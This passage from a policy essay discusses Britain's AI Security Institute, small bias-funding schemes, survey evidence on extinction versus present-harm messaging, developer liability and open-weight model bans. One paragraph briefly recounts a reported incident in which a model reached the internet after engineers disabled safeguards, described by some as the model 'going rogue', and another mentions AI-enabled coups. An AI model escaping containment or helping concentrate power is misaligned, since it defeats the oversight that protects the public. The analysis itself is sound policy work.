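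The government answered that other bodies would do this work. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme for reducing bias, and work on AI assurance (checks on whether organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly).

Specialisation does have advantages. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) considers the institute highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and attracted technical experts who could earn more in the private sector. Many of those experts might never have joined an equality regulator, so hiring them didn't necessarily take staff away from work on discrimination.

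But the scheme Kyle named was small and about to end. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report by his former department, DSIT, records that four projects shared just over £465,000 and that the scheme ended in March 2025, the month after his letter. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, so it receives as much every two and a half days as the scheme gave out in total. This comparison leaves out the equality and data-protection regulators, which are continuing their own work on AI. Despite the small budget, all four projects found some bias. In one, language models ranked almost identical CVs differently depending on the race and gender suggested by the applicants' names.

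In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that Britain still had no single body coordinating AI regulation, and that some people harmed by AI would be unable to get redress. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The narrower remit could have been a sensible division of labour, but nobody gave comparable resources to the work it left out. It was probably a loss for people trying to get the government to deal with bias.

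It is much less clear that talk of extinction caused that loss. The renamed institute also got a new team to work on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated child abuse images, two of the present harms on Ball's list. The government was therefore separating security from fairness, not future harms from present ones. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes the government's approach to AI as focused on growth, and ministers who wanted companies to adopt AI quickly may have had reasons to give bias less attention even if nobody had been warning about extinction. (When the drafters of the EU's Code made discrimination a lower priority, they too had another reason, the legal definition of systemic risk.)

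### How the two agendas can help each other

Some people think that attention to extreme risk increases concern about AI's other problems, contrary to what critics claim. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* borrows a term from economics. Two goods, such as printers and ink, are complements if people who buy more of one want more of the other. Similarly, someone who starts to worry about extinction might begin to notice AI's other harms.

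The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi offer slight support for the view that attention to extreme risk can increase concern about present harms. In Study 1, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The rise in Study 3 was smaller and not statistically significant, so the headlines may have had little effect in either direction.

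Concern about present harms could also help efforts to prevent extreme ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. According to a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, which co-wrote the paper, risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The Centre argues that campaigns about everyday harms can create public demand for laws that reduce AI's risks more broadly. This would depend on what the laws required, since retraining people who lose their jobs, for example, would not help prevent an engineered pandemic.

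Legal liability could serve both agendas. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent faults. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety and security, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's approach. If developers had to pay for the harm their systems did, a job applicant rejected by a biased model could claim compensation, and companies would have a stronger reason to contain their AI agents.

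Ball's account of the Hugging Face breach cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's poor security, because its engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Saying the model had "gone rogue" draws attention away from what the engineers did, which a liability claim would depend on. Liability would work less well against the worst outcomes, since the damage could exceed what a company can pay, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue.

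The two agendas conflict over models that anyone can download. Developers can't take back such a model after publishing it, and users can remove its safeguards. A ban on publishing the most capable models could therefore make it harder for terrorists to get help with a weapon. But Richards and colleagues warn that such limits may hinder efforts to make AI more transparent and prevent monopolies. Outside researchers can test a downloadable model for bias without the company's permission, and small firms can build products on it without depending on a few large suppliers.

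A ban could lower one extreme risk but raise another, because fewer people would control the most capable AI, which is one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup. Governments could reduce the conflict by restricting only models that exceed a stated level of danger and requiring developers to give independent researchers access to them. Researchers could then still look for bias, but small firms would be just as dependent on the companies that controlled the models.
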